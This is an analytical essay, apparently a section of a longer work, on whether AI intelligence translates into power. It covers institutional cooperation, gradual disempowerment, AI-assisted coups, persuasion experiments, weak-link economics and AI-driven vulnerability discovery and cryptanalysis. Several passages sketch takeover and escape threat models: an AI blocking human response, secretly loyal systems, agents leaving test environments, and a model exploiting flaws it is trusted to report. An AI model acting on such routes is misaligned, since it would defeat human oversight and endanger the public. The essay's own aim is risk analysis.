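Both groups want governments to watch for a secret intelligence explosion, and both agree that nobody should give today's AI independent control over data centers, nuclear weapons, technology companies or government decisions. If people ignored this advice, slow adoption in the rest of the economy would offer little protection, because a frightened government could hand such decisions to an AI long before most businesses adopted the technology.

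## Power as authority and cooperation

A frightened government could hand decisions to an AI because soldiers, judges and tax officials already carry out the government's orders. They would ignore the same orders from a stranger, however brilliant. Some social scientists think people who expect intelligence to bring power forget this. Jon Lindsay, in Perry World House's *AGI Eschatology and Security Scatology*, quotes OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, as writing that with abundant intelligence and energy "(and good governance)" people could in theory have anything else, but for a political scientist good governance is the hard part.

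The objection has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Power over large numbers of people consists in their obedience and cooperation.
2. People obey and cooperate because of offices, laws, trust and ownership.
3. Reasoning better does not give anyone an office, a legal right, a good reputation or property.
4. Therefore intelligence does not by itself bring power over large numbers of people.

Large-scale power consists mostly of obedience, since a general can't make 100,000 soldiers march by pushing them. Offices, laws, trust and ownership explain much of this obedience, and fear and persuasion explain some of it too. But whoever controls a dam's floodgates has power over the valley below even if nobody there obeys. Such exceptions will become more common if machines take over the work that soldiers and officials do now.

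The claim that better reasoning does not confer these things is more doubtful. Nobody becomes a judge just by understanding the law, but people use their intelligence to win elections, earn trust and buy property. The argument therefore works against the view that an AI could rule without human help. It doesn't defeat the middle form of the conversion claim, because an AI might win that help in time.

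### An adviser, a tsar and a programmer

Niccolò Machiavelli understood power about as well as anyone has. He was a senior official in Florence until 1512, when the Medici family returned to power and dismissed him. The next year the new government imprisoned and tortured him. He then wrote *The Prince*, still one of the best-known books on how to gain and keep power, and dedicated it to a Medici in the hope of a job. He eventually got some minor work, but never his old position. A clever adviser needs someone powerful to listen, and the Medici had reasons to distrust Machiavelli. An AI would have the same problem if its developers had begun to suspect it.

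Tsar Nicholas II of Russia had the opposite combination. Few historians think he was good at ruling, yet millions of soldiers served under him because he had inherited the throne. In March 1917 the garrison in Petrograd, his capital, refused to keep firing on crowds and joined them. He abdicated within days. His intelligence had not changed, but people had stopped obeying him.

Both cases support the social scientists, but Linus Torvalds's career is harder for them to explain. In 1991 Torvalds, a student in Helsinki, put the core of a small operating system online and invited comments. Much of the internet now runs on that system, Linux, and he still has the final say over what goes into its core. He had no formal authority over the programmers who contributed, most of whom worked for someone else. They accepted his decisions because his software was useful and his judgment was usually good.

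Intelligence can lead to authority when it makes someone useful, and an AI could gain authority in the same way. But Torvalds took years to gain his authority, and it covers one piece of software. Programmers who dislike his decisions can copy the code and start their own version. People who relied on an AI for their electricity or their defence might find it much harder to stop using it.

### How organisations lose information

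A ruler whom everyone obeys still has to know what is going on. *AI as Social Technology* (2026), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute by the political scientist Henry Farrell and the statistician Cosma Shalizi, gives reasons to doubt that AI will solve this problem.

Farrell and Shalizi trace today's debate about AI to the science fiction of the 1990s, above all to Vinge's essay and novels, and call it a scandal that this dream of a Singularity still shapes the discussion. They say many of the people who built and funded modern AI believed in it and planned their businesses around it. They prefer to say that the Singularity began two centuries ago, with the Industrial Revolution, and turned out messier than anyone could have known.

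This history starts too late, since Good described an intelligence explosion in 1959. A belief can also come from a novel and still be true. The more important part of the essay builds on Herbert Simon, who helped found AI research and won a Nobel Prize in economics. Simon's idea of bounded rationality is that people have far too little time and brainpower to find the best choice in a complicated world, so they settle for one that is good enough. They also build institutions that divide the work of noticing and deciding among many people.

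Farrell and Shalizi argue that markets, bureaucracies and democracies all work by throwing information away. A price reduces everything about how a loaf was made to one number, and a census reduces a family to a few categories. Nobody could coordinate millions of people without such summaries, but the choice of what to leave out helps some people and hurts others.

Grain traders in nineteenth-century Chicago, for example, sorted grain into a few broad grades so that buyers did not have to inspect every load. Grain elevator owners learned to mix good grain with worse until the mixture barely qualified for the higher grade. Farmers felt the owners were stealing from them but had trouble explaining how.

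On this view, a language model is another summary, made from an enormous amount of human writing. It can make some organisations work much better. The branches of the American armed forces use such different jargon that the Defense Department runs a programme to standardise it, and a language model could translate between them. It could also find a connection between papers in a Nebraska field office and statistics in Florida. But developers train these models to do well on average, which can make them unreliable in rare cases. A model's output may not show that a case is rare.

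Farrell and Shalizi argue mainly against the idea that AI could replace bureaucracy. People who believe this tend to picture a bureaucracy as a chain of command in which orders get distorted on the way down. On this view, AI agents that carried out every order exactly would give leaders what they want. Someone close to DOGE, Elon Musk's programme of cuts to the US government, told one of the two writers that firing many experts would not harm national security, because AGI would arrive in 2026 anyway.

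They reply that officials do much more than pass on orders. During the Depression, the Work Projects Administration had to choose between projects that would stimulate the economy and projects that would help the unemployed immediately. A more intelligent adviser could predict the results of each choice more accurately, but no calculation can determine how much weight each goal should get. Officials at every level make such choices while adjusting to one another.

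Better technology may not even give leaders better information. China's central government has judged provincial officials partly by economic growth, so some officials have manipulated the figures. If Beijing used a language model to assess them instead, they could fill the files with documents written to raise their ratings. Dictators also frighten people into hiding their opinions, which deprives an AI of the data it would need to predict a revolt. Farrell and Shalizi's "hesitant bet" is that bureaucracies with AI will be harder to control than enthusiasts hope or critics fear.

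Their evidence is stronger against AI producing perfect government than against AI producing power. They point out that under Mao, provincial officials exaggerated harvests, the central government took the crops, and more than 30 million people starved. Yet Mao's government stayed in power. A ruler can be disastrously wrong about the harvest and still keep power if opponents can't organise, and an AI would likewise need only better information than its rivals to gain power.

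Their doubts about how statistical models handle anything truly new also look too broad now that an AI has proved the Unique Games Conjecture with a completely new construction. But their point still applies in a benefits office, because a computer can check a proof, while no similar check shows whether an official has misjudged an unusual applicant.

Milton Mueller of Georgia Tech attacks the belief more directly. His *Artificial General Intelligence* (2025), published in the *Journal of Cyber Policy*, calls AGI an illusion that distracts people from governing digital technology. The Internet Governance Project's *did agi write this paper* (2024), which summarises an earlier version, lists two of the mistakes he sees. One is attributing human desires, such as self-preservation, to machines. The other is assuming that superior calculation would give an AGI unlimited control over physical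 resources and social institutions. Mueller worries that the myth of an all-powerful AGI draws attention away from the risks of particular AI products and encourages governments to centralise control over the digital economy.

He is right that calculating well doesn't imply unlimited control, and this is a serious problem for the strong form of the belief. But most takeover scenarios don't require an all-powerful AI. Control of one leading company or one army might be enough.

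### What happens if people hand authority over

The social scientists' premises do little to rule out a future in which people themselves give AI positions of authority and property. Christiano sketched such a future in 2019, and *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) describes in more detail how each institution could change.

"Gradual Disempowerment" starts from the observation that societies serve people fairly well partly because they need people. Citizens influence the economy and the state deliberately, by voting and choosing what to buy, but also just by being necessary. Workers earn about 60 percent of US national income, and consumers account for about 70 percent of spending, so most businesses have to employ people and sell them things they want.

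Suppose AI can do most mental work better and more cheaply than people. A company that has a person check every important decision will then be slower and more expensive than a rival that lets AI decide, and may go out of business. Employers also have to pay payroll taxes and obey safety rules for human staff. Once students expect AI to take over a profession, fewer of them train for it, which gives companies another reason to use AI. As wages fall, people have less to spend, so businesses have less reason to care what they want.

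The state could change in a similar way. Governments have needed their citizens as taxpayers, soldiers and officials, which gave them a reason to educate people and listen to them. Kulveit and colleagues compare the future with some oil-rich states today, whose rulers depend less on taxing their citizens and can buy the loyalty of the army and the elite. A government that lived on taxes from AI companies would also have less need to listen to its citizens. If AI also did the work of the police and the army, there would be no officers or soldiers to refuse an order to fire on protesters.

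Culture has had a safeguard too, because ideas could spread only through people. An ideology that destroyed its followers tended to disappear with them. If AI systems write most of what people read, keep people company and pass ideas to one another, a harmful ideology could survive without benefiting anyone.

People would presumably try to stop this, but one remedy can create another problem. If a government taxed AI companies and paid everyone an income, people would depend on a government that no longer needed them. Meanwhile, companies could spend their growing profits lobbying against any limits. In the milder outcome, people live comfortably but have little say in what happens. In the worse one, AI systems outbid them for land and energy until people can't afford to live.

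None of this requires an AI to disobey anyone or plan a takeover, so the weak form of the conversion claim is enough, as it was for Christiano's scenario.

Competition does not necessarily lead to disempowerment. *Why do we need social singularity* (2026) criticises such scenarios for assuming that technological progress continues uninterrupted while people lose influence. Mass unemployment could lead voters to restrict AI or deprive investors of customers, and either could slow its development. Keeping people involved also need not put a company at a disadvantage if all its rivals must do the same. Regulators require airlines to have two pilots on large passenger jets, so no airline gains an advantage by flying with one. Such a rule is much harder to enforce between countries, especially when they fear each other's armies.

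The comparison with oil states is also imperfect. Norway was already a democracy when it found large amounts of oil in 1969, and it has remained one. That suggests strong institutions can survive when a government needs its citizens' money less. But Norwegians still pay taxes, do most of the country's work and serve in its army, so Norway's example doesn't show what happens when a state needs none of these from its citizens.

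Kulveit and colleagues admit that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan to prevent gradual disempowerment. They suggest starting by measuring it, for example by tracking how many major corporate decisions AI makes and how much money it spends without supervision.

### Coups and companies

People could also lose their influence much faster. Tom Davidson and two colleagues at Forethought argued in 2025 that AI could help a small group seize power, because the group would no longer need many people to cooperate. A head of state could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey no one else. Developers could build secret loyalty to themselves into systems that an army later used. Or a few people at a leading AI company could keep its best models for themselves and use them to plan a coup and hack their opponents.

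Nicholas II lost power when his garrison stopped obeying him, and a garrison of obedient robots might have saved him. This is a strong reply to the claim that power consists in other people's cooperation. Every past ruler depended on that cooperation because there was no other way to rule. But the example doesn't show that intelligence alone brings power, since a ruler like Nicholas already has an office, a budget and an army.

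The leader would still need people until the machines were in place. Generals would have to accept the robots, engineers to install them, and lawmakers might have to pay for them. Each group could object, though they might not realise what they were helping to build. The plan also requires AI that reliably does what its owner wants. If Farrell and Shalizi are right that AI will be hard to control, a would-be dictator could replace human soldiers with machines that also disobey.

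A company run by AI would face less suspicion. Patel expects automated firms to win by ordinary competition. If a company's product is good, customers buy it without having to obey the company or even like it, banks lend the company money, and courts protect its property. An AI that managed such a company would benefit from ownership and law without anyone having decided that AIs should have power.

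The owners could still legally replace the AI, but in practice they would need to understand what it was doing and have another way to run the company. Shareholders who are getting rich also have little reason to ask what the AI is doing. This route fits the middle form of the conversion claim quite well, although it would probably take years, and governments can break up companies or change the laws that protect them.

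### Can AI talk people into cooperating?

An AI with no position of authority or property could still try to persuade people to help it. Persuasion is a measurable way of turning intelligence into cooperation, and researchers ran several large experiments on it in 2025 and 2026.

In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 76,977 British adults talk with one of 19 language models about one of 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a political opinion from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. The most persuasive standard model, a version of GPT-4o, moved participants almost 12 points towards its side, compared with people who had no persuasive conversation. A month after the conversations with GPT-4o, 36 to 42 percent of the immediate effect remained.

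Greater general ability made models only slightly more persuasive. A model trained with ten times as much computing power was only about 1.6 points more persuasive, while two versions of GPT-4o that differed only in their later training were 3.5 points apart. Computing power is a rough measure of intelligence, but these results suggest that training a model to persuade increases its persuasiveness more than making it bigger does. The models were most persuasive when researchers told them to provide plenty of facts and evidence, but the methods that made them more persuasive also made them less accurate.

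In this study, personal information added less than half a point on average, though many people worry that AI will manipulate them by tailoring its arguments to their personalities. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) also found that tailored messages were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one. It found no clear benefit from interaction either, whereas in the British study a conversation was 41 to 52 percent more persuasive than a 200-word message.

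A more demanding test is whether AI can beat people who are good at persuasion. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared the two in 18,978 text conversations with 6,923 participants, who did not know whether they were talking to a person or a machine. The table shows how many more points the AI moved participants' opinions than each group of human persuaders did.

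| Human persuaders | AI's lead, in points |
|---|---|
| Ordinary members of the public | 8.2 |
| The best performers in a persuasion tournament | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters, including four world champions | 4.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 5.9 |

The debaters chose the issues, had about eight paid hours to prepare, and could win up to £1,000. Many of them later spent another eight hours with a tool that showed what the AI would have written in their place, but they still lost to the AI by about 4 points. None of the 275 people in the first two studies had an estimated effect as large as the AI's average.

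The AI's advantage came mainly from speed. It wrote nearly 300 words in under a second, while a debater took about a minute and a half to write 54. When researchers made the AI write at human speed and length, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37, and its lead over the coached debaters vanished. So the AI apparently won by giving people more information than a human could type, not by understanding them more deeply. Participants were bad at telling which of its claims were true.

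The AI was also better at getting people to give money. Participants could donate any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with people who had an unrelated chat, those who talked to the AI gave about 21 pence more, and those who talked to canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for years gave about 7 pence more. Narayanan and Kapoor had predicted that AI would not be much better than trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests. This result is at most a mild test of that prediction, because participants were giving away only part of a small bonus.

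Most of these effects faded. When the researchers contacted participants again in September 2026, typically ten months after the conversations about politics, the AI's effect on opinions had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had dropped from 7.3 points to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero. After about four and a half months, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new decision to donate.

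This matters more for some kinds of power than for others. A ruler needs obedience that lasts for years and survives bad news, which is far more than a 1.9-point change in opinion. But a fraudster needs only one transfer from a bookkeeper, and an AI trying to escape might need only one mistake from one engineer. Averages over thousands of strangers are weak evidence of how easily an AI could persuade a particular engineer who expected it to try.

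An AI may be able to get people to act without changing their minds. For *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026), Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues asked 14,779 people to talk with an AI, then gave them the chance to sign a real petition with their name and email address. A persuasive conversation raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one study and 19.7 in the other. The AI was no better at getting signatures when it was better at changing opinions, and providing facts about the issue was the least effective of eight strategies. The effect on signing was concentrated among people who already supported the cause. An AI looking for human allies might therefore do better to find people who already want something similar than to convert its opponents.

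An AI would still have to get people's attention. These experiments paid people to talk to an AI, often for around ten minutes, and strangers online have no such reason to listen. Suspicion may also protect people. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026), researchers warned some participants before an AI tried to change their views, and the warning gave them some protection. But Hackenburg and colleagues cite evidence that labelling a message as AI-generated does not make it less persuasive.

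Hundreds of millions of people talk to chatbots every week, so a company with a popular chatbot already has a large audience. Its staff could decide which political positions the chatbot will argue for, so persuasive AI may give more power to the companies that own it than to the AI itself. An AI that secretly had its own goals would have access to the same audience. The effect of one conversation fades, so how much power either would gain depends largely on whether the effects of hundreds of conversations with the same chatbot would add up, which these experiments did not test.

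## Why limits on growth may not limit harm

An AI trying to govern people would need their cooperation for years, but one trying only to cause damage, or helping a person do so, would need much less. Charles Jones, whose work on weak links is a large part of the case for expecting slow growth, now thinks weak links may bring some of AI's dangers sooner.

### One broken link

In a June interview that McDowell (2026) wrote up for Stanford's business school, Jones compared production to a chain with twenty links. The weakest links limit growth, but someone who wants to cause harm only has to break one link to make the whole chain useless. Jones concluded that the benefits of AI will take a long time to arrive, while the harms could come very quickly. His examples of harm were attacks that shut down the electricity grid or set people's bank balances to zero. In the current abstract of his paper,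 Jones adds a break-in at a virology laboratory.

Jones reached this view only recently. In February 2026 he ended a talk by advising people to use the years before the big changes to prepare. By May he had added a warning that "harms can come quickly", with Anthropic's Mythos model as the example. He told an interviewer that his simulations of slow growth had reassured him at first, because he assumed that weak links would delay dangerous AI too. He is now probably more worried than he was a year ago.

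Jones also worries about how many people could cause harm. He thinks the world has avoided nuclear disaster partly because very few people can launch a weapon. If all eight billion people had a launch button and only one in a hundred million would ever press it, 80 people would still do so. An AI that could design a deadly virus for anyone who asked might give people a similar power, although Jones accepts that a terrorist might also need a laboratory.

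Slow adoption offers little protection against harm. The blog Future Economist, summarising a lecture by Jones, points out that most of the benefits require AI to do every task in a chain, while harm can come from using it in only a few places. A criminal gang, for example, can start using a new system the day it comes out.

Jones thinks this strengthens the case for spending much more on safety. He values preventing one death at $10 million, so removing a 1 percent risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than a year of US output per person. Spread over twenty years, that would justify spending about 5 percent of GDP annually. Jones admits that his calculation leaves out how well the spending would work, but he thinks a much smaller sum of $100 billion, a third of 1 percent of US GDP, is easy to justify.

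### Nine times in ten

Suppose a factory needs ten independent steps to make its product, and each step succeeds nine times in ten. All ten succeed with probability 0.9^10, or about 0.35. Now suppose a defence has ten independent points, and each one holds against an attack nine times in ten. The defender, like the factory owner, needs all ten to work, and the chance of that is again about 0.35. The attacker needs only one point to fail, and the chance that at least one does is about 0.65.

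More reliable parts help both the owner and the defender. If each of the ten points held 99 times in 100, an attacker would get through about 10 percent of the time. But a large organisation has far more than ten points to defend. With 100 equally reliable points, the attacker would get through 63 percent of the time.

This arithmetic holds only if the points fail independently, and often they don't. If all ten run the same software, one flaw may open all of them. If all ten always fail together, the chance of any break falls from 65 to 10 percent, but any break opens all ten.

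It also assumes that one break is enough. Engineers try to prevent this by layering defences, so that an intruder who gets past one meets another. If an attacker had to pass ten independent layers, and each failed one time in ten, an attack would succeed once in ten billion attempts. Real layers are much less independent, since one careless administrator can weaken several. Still, whether one failure can ruin a whole system depends partly on how people build it, and they can include spare parts, backups and ways to run it by hand.

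### An attack is also a chain

Jones compares all the steps of production with only the last step of an attack. An attacker first has to find a weakness, work out how to use it, get in, avoid being noticed and reach something important. If each of these five steps succeeds 70 percent of the time, the whole attack succeeds only about 17 percent of the time.

Repeated attempts can make up for a low success rate when any victim will do. Ten independent attempts, each with a 17 percent chance of success, give an 84 percent chance of at least one success, and software can make thousands of attempts. This suits a criminal who will take a ransom from any hospital, but it is much less useful to an AI that needs control of one particular army.

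Holding on to power takes many more steps than causing damage. Every month, a ruler needs electricity, supplies, information, and people or machines that follow orders. If an AI has seized control of a country and has a 90 percent chance of keeping it through each month, its chance of lasting two years is only about 8 percent. Once the AI is in charge, Jones's asymmetry works against it, because its opponents can look for the one link it can't do without.

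In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights, and hospitals postponed operations. As Jones would predict, one small mistake caused enormous disruption. But nobody gained power from it, and nearly all the computers were working again within about ten days.

For these reasons, I think the asymmetry supports fears of disruption much more than fears of takeover. A terrorist may not care which links break, but an AI that wants to take over also has a reason to leave some intact, since it needs the electricity grid at least as much as people do.

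Disruption could still help an AI take over. To stop an AI, people have to notice what it is doing, agree that it is dangerous, decide on a response and carry it out. Each step depends on the one before, so the AI might have to block only one. In Christiano's scenario, the AI prevents agreement by making it unclear who is causing the trouble. This could give it time, but it would still have to build or capture everything a ruler needs. Some damage, such as a pandemic, would be catastrophic even if nobody gained from it.

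### Twice as many flaws

Computer security is a good test of both sides of this argument because attackers and defenders already use AI. A vulnerability is a software flaw that an attacker could use to break in or cause damage. Researchers recorded more than 100,000 of them between January and mid-November 2026, more than twice the total for 2025, according to *Deux fois plus de failles de sécurité recensées en 2026 qu’en 2025* (Loupia, 2026). The security company VulnCheck believes researchers found most of them with AI's help.

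Cornelißen (2026), in *100.000 CVEs*, reports that the share of these flaws that attackers exploit has stayed at about 1.4 percent. If that share stays the same, twice as many flaws means twice as many exploited, or roughly 1,400 instead of 670.

Other counts differ on whether exploitation has increased. Google's researchers found that it had grown by almost 100 percent (Woollacott, 2026, *Vulnerability disclosures are rocketing, but AI is changing the types of flaw*). By their narrower count, attackers exploited 141 flaws in the first eight months of 2026, compared with 127 in all of 2025 (Greig, 2026, *Google*). But the US government's catalogue of exploited flaws had shown no increase by late July, according to a Chinese summary of a Bloomberg report (IT之家, 2026, *AI推动软件漏洞发现速度大幅加快，今年数量较去年预计翻番*).

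The 1.4 percent figure may also hide a change. Zero Day Clock, a website that tracks exploitation, deliberately does not divide exploited flaws by recorded ones. More organisations can now give flaws an official number, so the recorded total has grown partly for administrative reasons. If many of the additional flaws would have gone unrecorded a few years ago, the share of comparable flaws that attackers exploit may have risen.

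Even so, attackers are clearly not using most of the flaws AI can find. Poireault (2026) reports in *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild* that a VulnCheck researcher thought in July that AI was helping people find flaws more than it was helping attackers exploit them. The steps that come after finding a flaw still seem to hold most attackers back.

But attackers have become faster. An adviser at the security company Recorded Future, cited by IT之家, estimated that attackers' average time to exploit a flaw fell from 72 hours in 2025 to 24 in 2026. Baines (2026) reports in *OpenEMR Electronic Health Record Platform Under Siege* that in November, attackers reached decoy medical-records servers within 24 hours of the flaws receiving official numbers.

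Google's researchers attribute the rise in exploitation mainly to flaws that software makers have already fixed. Those flaws remain dangerous wherever someone hasn't installed the fix. Moody's estimates that patching an exploited flaw typically takes three months, according to an October headline in Infosecurity Magazine. Slow adoption, which delays the benefits of AI, also gives attackers more time.

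### More found than fixed

In April 2026 Anthropic started Project Glasswing to give defenders a head start. About 50 partners got access to Claude Mythos Preview to scan their own software, as Davison (2026) describes in *Anthropic widens Project Glasswing reach*. Anthropic also searches open-source software for flaws and reports them to the people who maintain the code.

By November 2 the project had produced 37,966 possible flaws. Anthropic had reported 4,866 of them to maintainers and listed 217 as fixed, according to Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*. Fewer than six in every thousand possible flaws had therefore been listed as fixed. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) reports that the number of possible flaws grew by nearly 12,000 in the last two months, while the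 number of fixes rose by only 15.

People are the weak link here, much as Jones's model would suggest. Anthropic said in October that it was "bottlenecked on our human capacity to validate these findings". It had manually reviewed about 6,000 of more than 29,000 findings. Maintainers also have to spend time on false alarms. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used program curl, received 45 reports from Anthropic. Of the first 34 he checked, 19 were not vulnerabilities and six were minor ones.

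These figures make the defenders look worse than they are. Cornelißen (2026) points out in *Glasswing* that Anthropic's public list leaves out what partners such as Microsoft and Cisco find and fix in their own products. Google fixed 433 flaws in a July update of its Chrome browser, 401 of them reported by its own staff. A similar update a year earlier fixed 11. Google owns the code, employs people to fix it and can send the new version to its users. A volunteer who maintains a program in their spare time can do much less with the same list of flaws.

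AI could write the fixes too, but two models from earlier in 2026 were not very good at this when tested. In *Frontier Models’ Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet asked ChatGPT 5.5 and Opus 4.8 to repair six serious and complicated flaws. The models rarely succeeded. They often closed only some of the ways to reach a flaw and sometimes changed how the program behaved. This is Jones's asymmetry on a small scale, since a repair has to close every route to stop an attacker who needs only one. But six difficult flaws are a small sample, and newer models may do better.

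### The PHP emergency

An estimated 70 percent of websites use the programming language PHP. On October 21, 2026, its developers released emergency fixes for two critical flaws, as The Next Web reported in *PHP rushes out emergency patches* (2026). Security researchers had found the flaws with the help of OpenAI and Google models and reported them to the developers.

News of the flaws leaked early. According to TechTarget's *PHP2Shell postmortem* (2026), many people feared that attackers with AI would move faster than the fixes, and the BBC, the Wikimedia Foundation and others temporarily limited access to their sites. SC Media UK reported on October 26, in *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* (2026), that attacks had succeeded against decoy servers a researcher had left vulnerable, but that nobody had reported mass exploitation.

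Jones was right that a lot can depend on one link. Two flaws in one piece of software put a large part of the web at risk, and the fear of an attack was enough to disrupt major sites. But attackers caused no widespread damage in the first five days, even though they had a huge number of possible targets. It helped that the people who found the flaws wanted them fixed. If criminals had found the flaws first, the developers might have learned about them only from the damage.

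AI agents can also begin an attack without a human attacker. Reuters reported in December 2026 that OpenAI and Anthropic had both disclosed that agents left test environments and entered other systems. Entering a system is only an early step towards power, far short of Bostrom's hacking superpower, which requires an AI to outdo the rest of the world combined.

### When the discovery is the weapon

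A flaw in one program usually gives an attacker access to the computers that run it, but a weakness in a common encryption method could expose messages, payments and software updates worldwide. If the weakness were severe enough, anyone who knew about it could exploit it with ordinary computers, without a laboratory, a factory or a permit.

Encryption is probably the best case for the strong form of the conversion claim. AI is already very good at mathematics, and a mathematical result in encryption could give someone power over the outside world almost immediately.

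On December 5, 2026, the two companies published the *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography*. They had found weaknesses and told the US government about them. They said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public. They also said they had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping people develop new attacks. Outsiders can't judge how serious the findings are because they are secret, but the companies are clearly treating the knowledge itself as something to guard.

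A record from September shows how different a less fundamental advance can be. RSA, a common type of encryption, relies on the difficulty of finding the two prime numbers that multiply to make a much larger number. Most people could work out that 3,233 is 53 times 61, but nobody knows a fast way to do this on an ordinary computer for numbers with hundreds of digits. Since 2020, the largest RSA challenge number publicly factored had been 829 bits long. According to PostQuantum.com's *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (2026), Stephen Weis of Anthropic used Claude to factor an 896-bit number on September 19, after an engineer using another company's AI agent had reached 862 bits on September 3.

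The AI agents adapted existing software to run on graphics chips, and the calculation also needed many machines that would otherwise have been idle. Weis warned that many organisations with large numbers of graphics chips could now break 1,024-bit keys, which some old systems may still use. Keys today are more often 2,048 bits long. By the standard estimate for the best known method, factoring a number of that length takes tens of billions of times as much work as factoring one of 896 bits. No realistic number of idle machines could make up that difference, but a new mathematical method might.

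Even breaking a code completely would not be enough to rule anyone. I. J. Good and Alan Turing helped read German messages during World War II, but the Allies still needed ships and aircraft to act on what they learned. They also had to hide their success, because the Germans could have changed their codes if they found out. An AI that used a secret method to empty bank accounts would also have trouble keeping it secret, since people would soon start looking for an explanation.

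But they might not be able to protect themselves quickly. The US government had set 2035 as its target for moving its systems to encryption that should resist quantum computers, more than a decade after it published the first standards. Some services could replace their encryption quickly, but banks, factories and armies have old equipment that is hard to update.

### Which side gains more

Defenders have some lasting advantages. They can search their own code before releasing it, and one fix can protect every user. Each version of a program also has a limited number of flaws, so a good enough search could eventually find nearly all of them.

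But defenders may have to fix nearly everything before they gain much. Suppose a program has 100 serious flaws, and an attacker's AI has a 20 percent chance of finding each one that remains. If the defenders fix 90 of them, the attacker still has an 89 percent chance of finding at least one of the other ten. If they fix 99, the chance falls to 20 percent. As with economic growth, most of the benefit comes from fixing the last few weak links.

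The calculation is too pessimistic if attackers and defenders tend to find the same flaws, because then the flaws defenders miss are also hard for attackers to find. There is some evidence that they do. More than 1,600 of Glasswing's findings were duplicates, and VulnCheck thinks the longer a finding waits, the more likely somebody else is to find and fix the flaw first. But an attacker could also find it during that wait, so the overlap helps defenders only if they act quickly.

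Which side gains more therefore depends largely on who gets the best models first and how soon fixes reach the computers that need them. Large companies with their own engineers will probably become safer. Small hospitals and town councils may become less safe, because AI makes attackers faster but does not give these organisations more staff. An escaped AI looking for somewhere to run could choose the least protected computers, so better security at Google would do little to stop it. It would have to get past much better defences to seize a bank or an army, and would then have to keep control.

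Defenders also have to trust the AI that checks their software. This is a small problem when the attacker is a criminal, but a much bigger one when the attacker might be the AI itself. A company that used its newest model to look for flaws in its own data center would be relying on a possible attacker to report the flaws it could exploit. The company could use an older model or a competitor's instead, but that model might miss flaws that the newest one would find.
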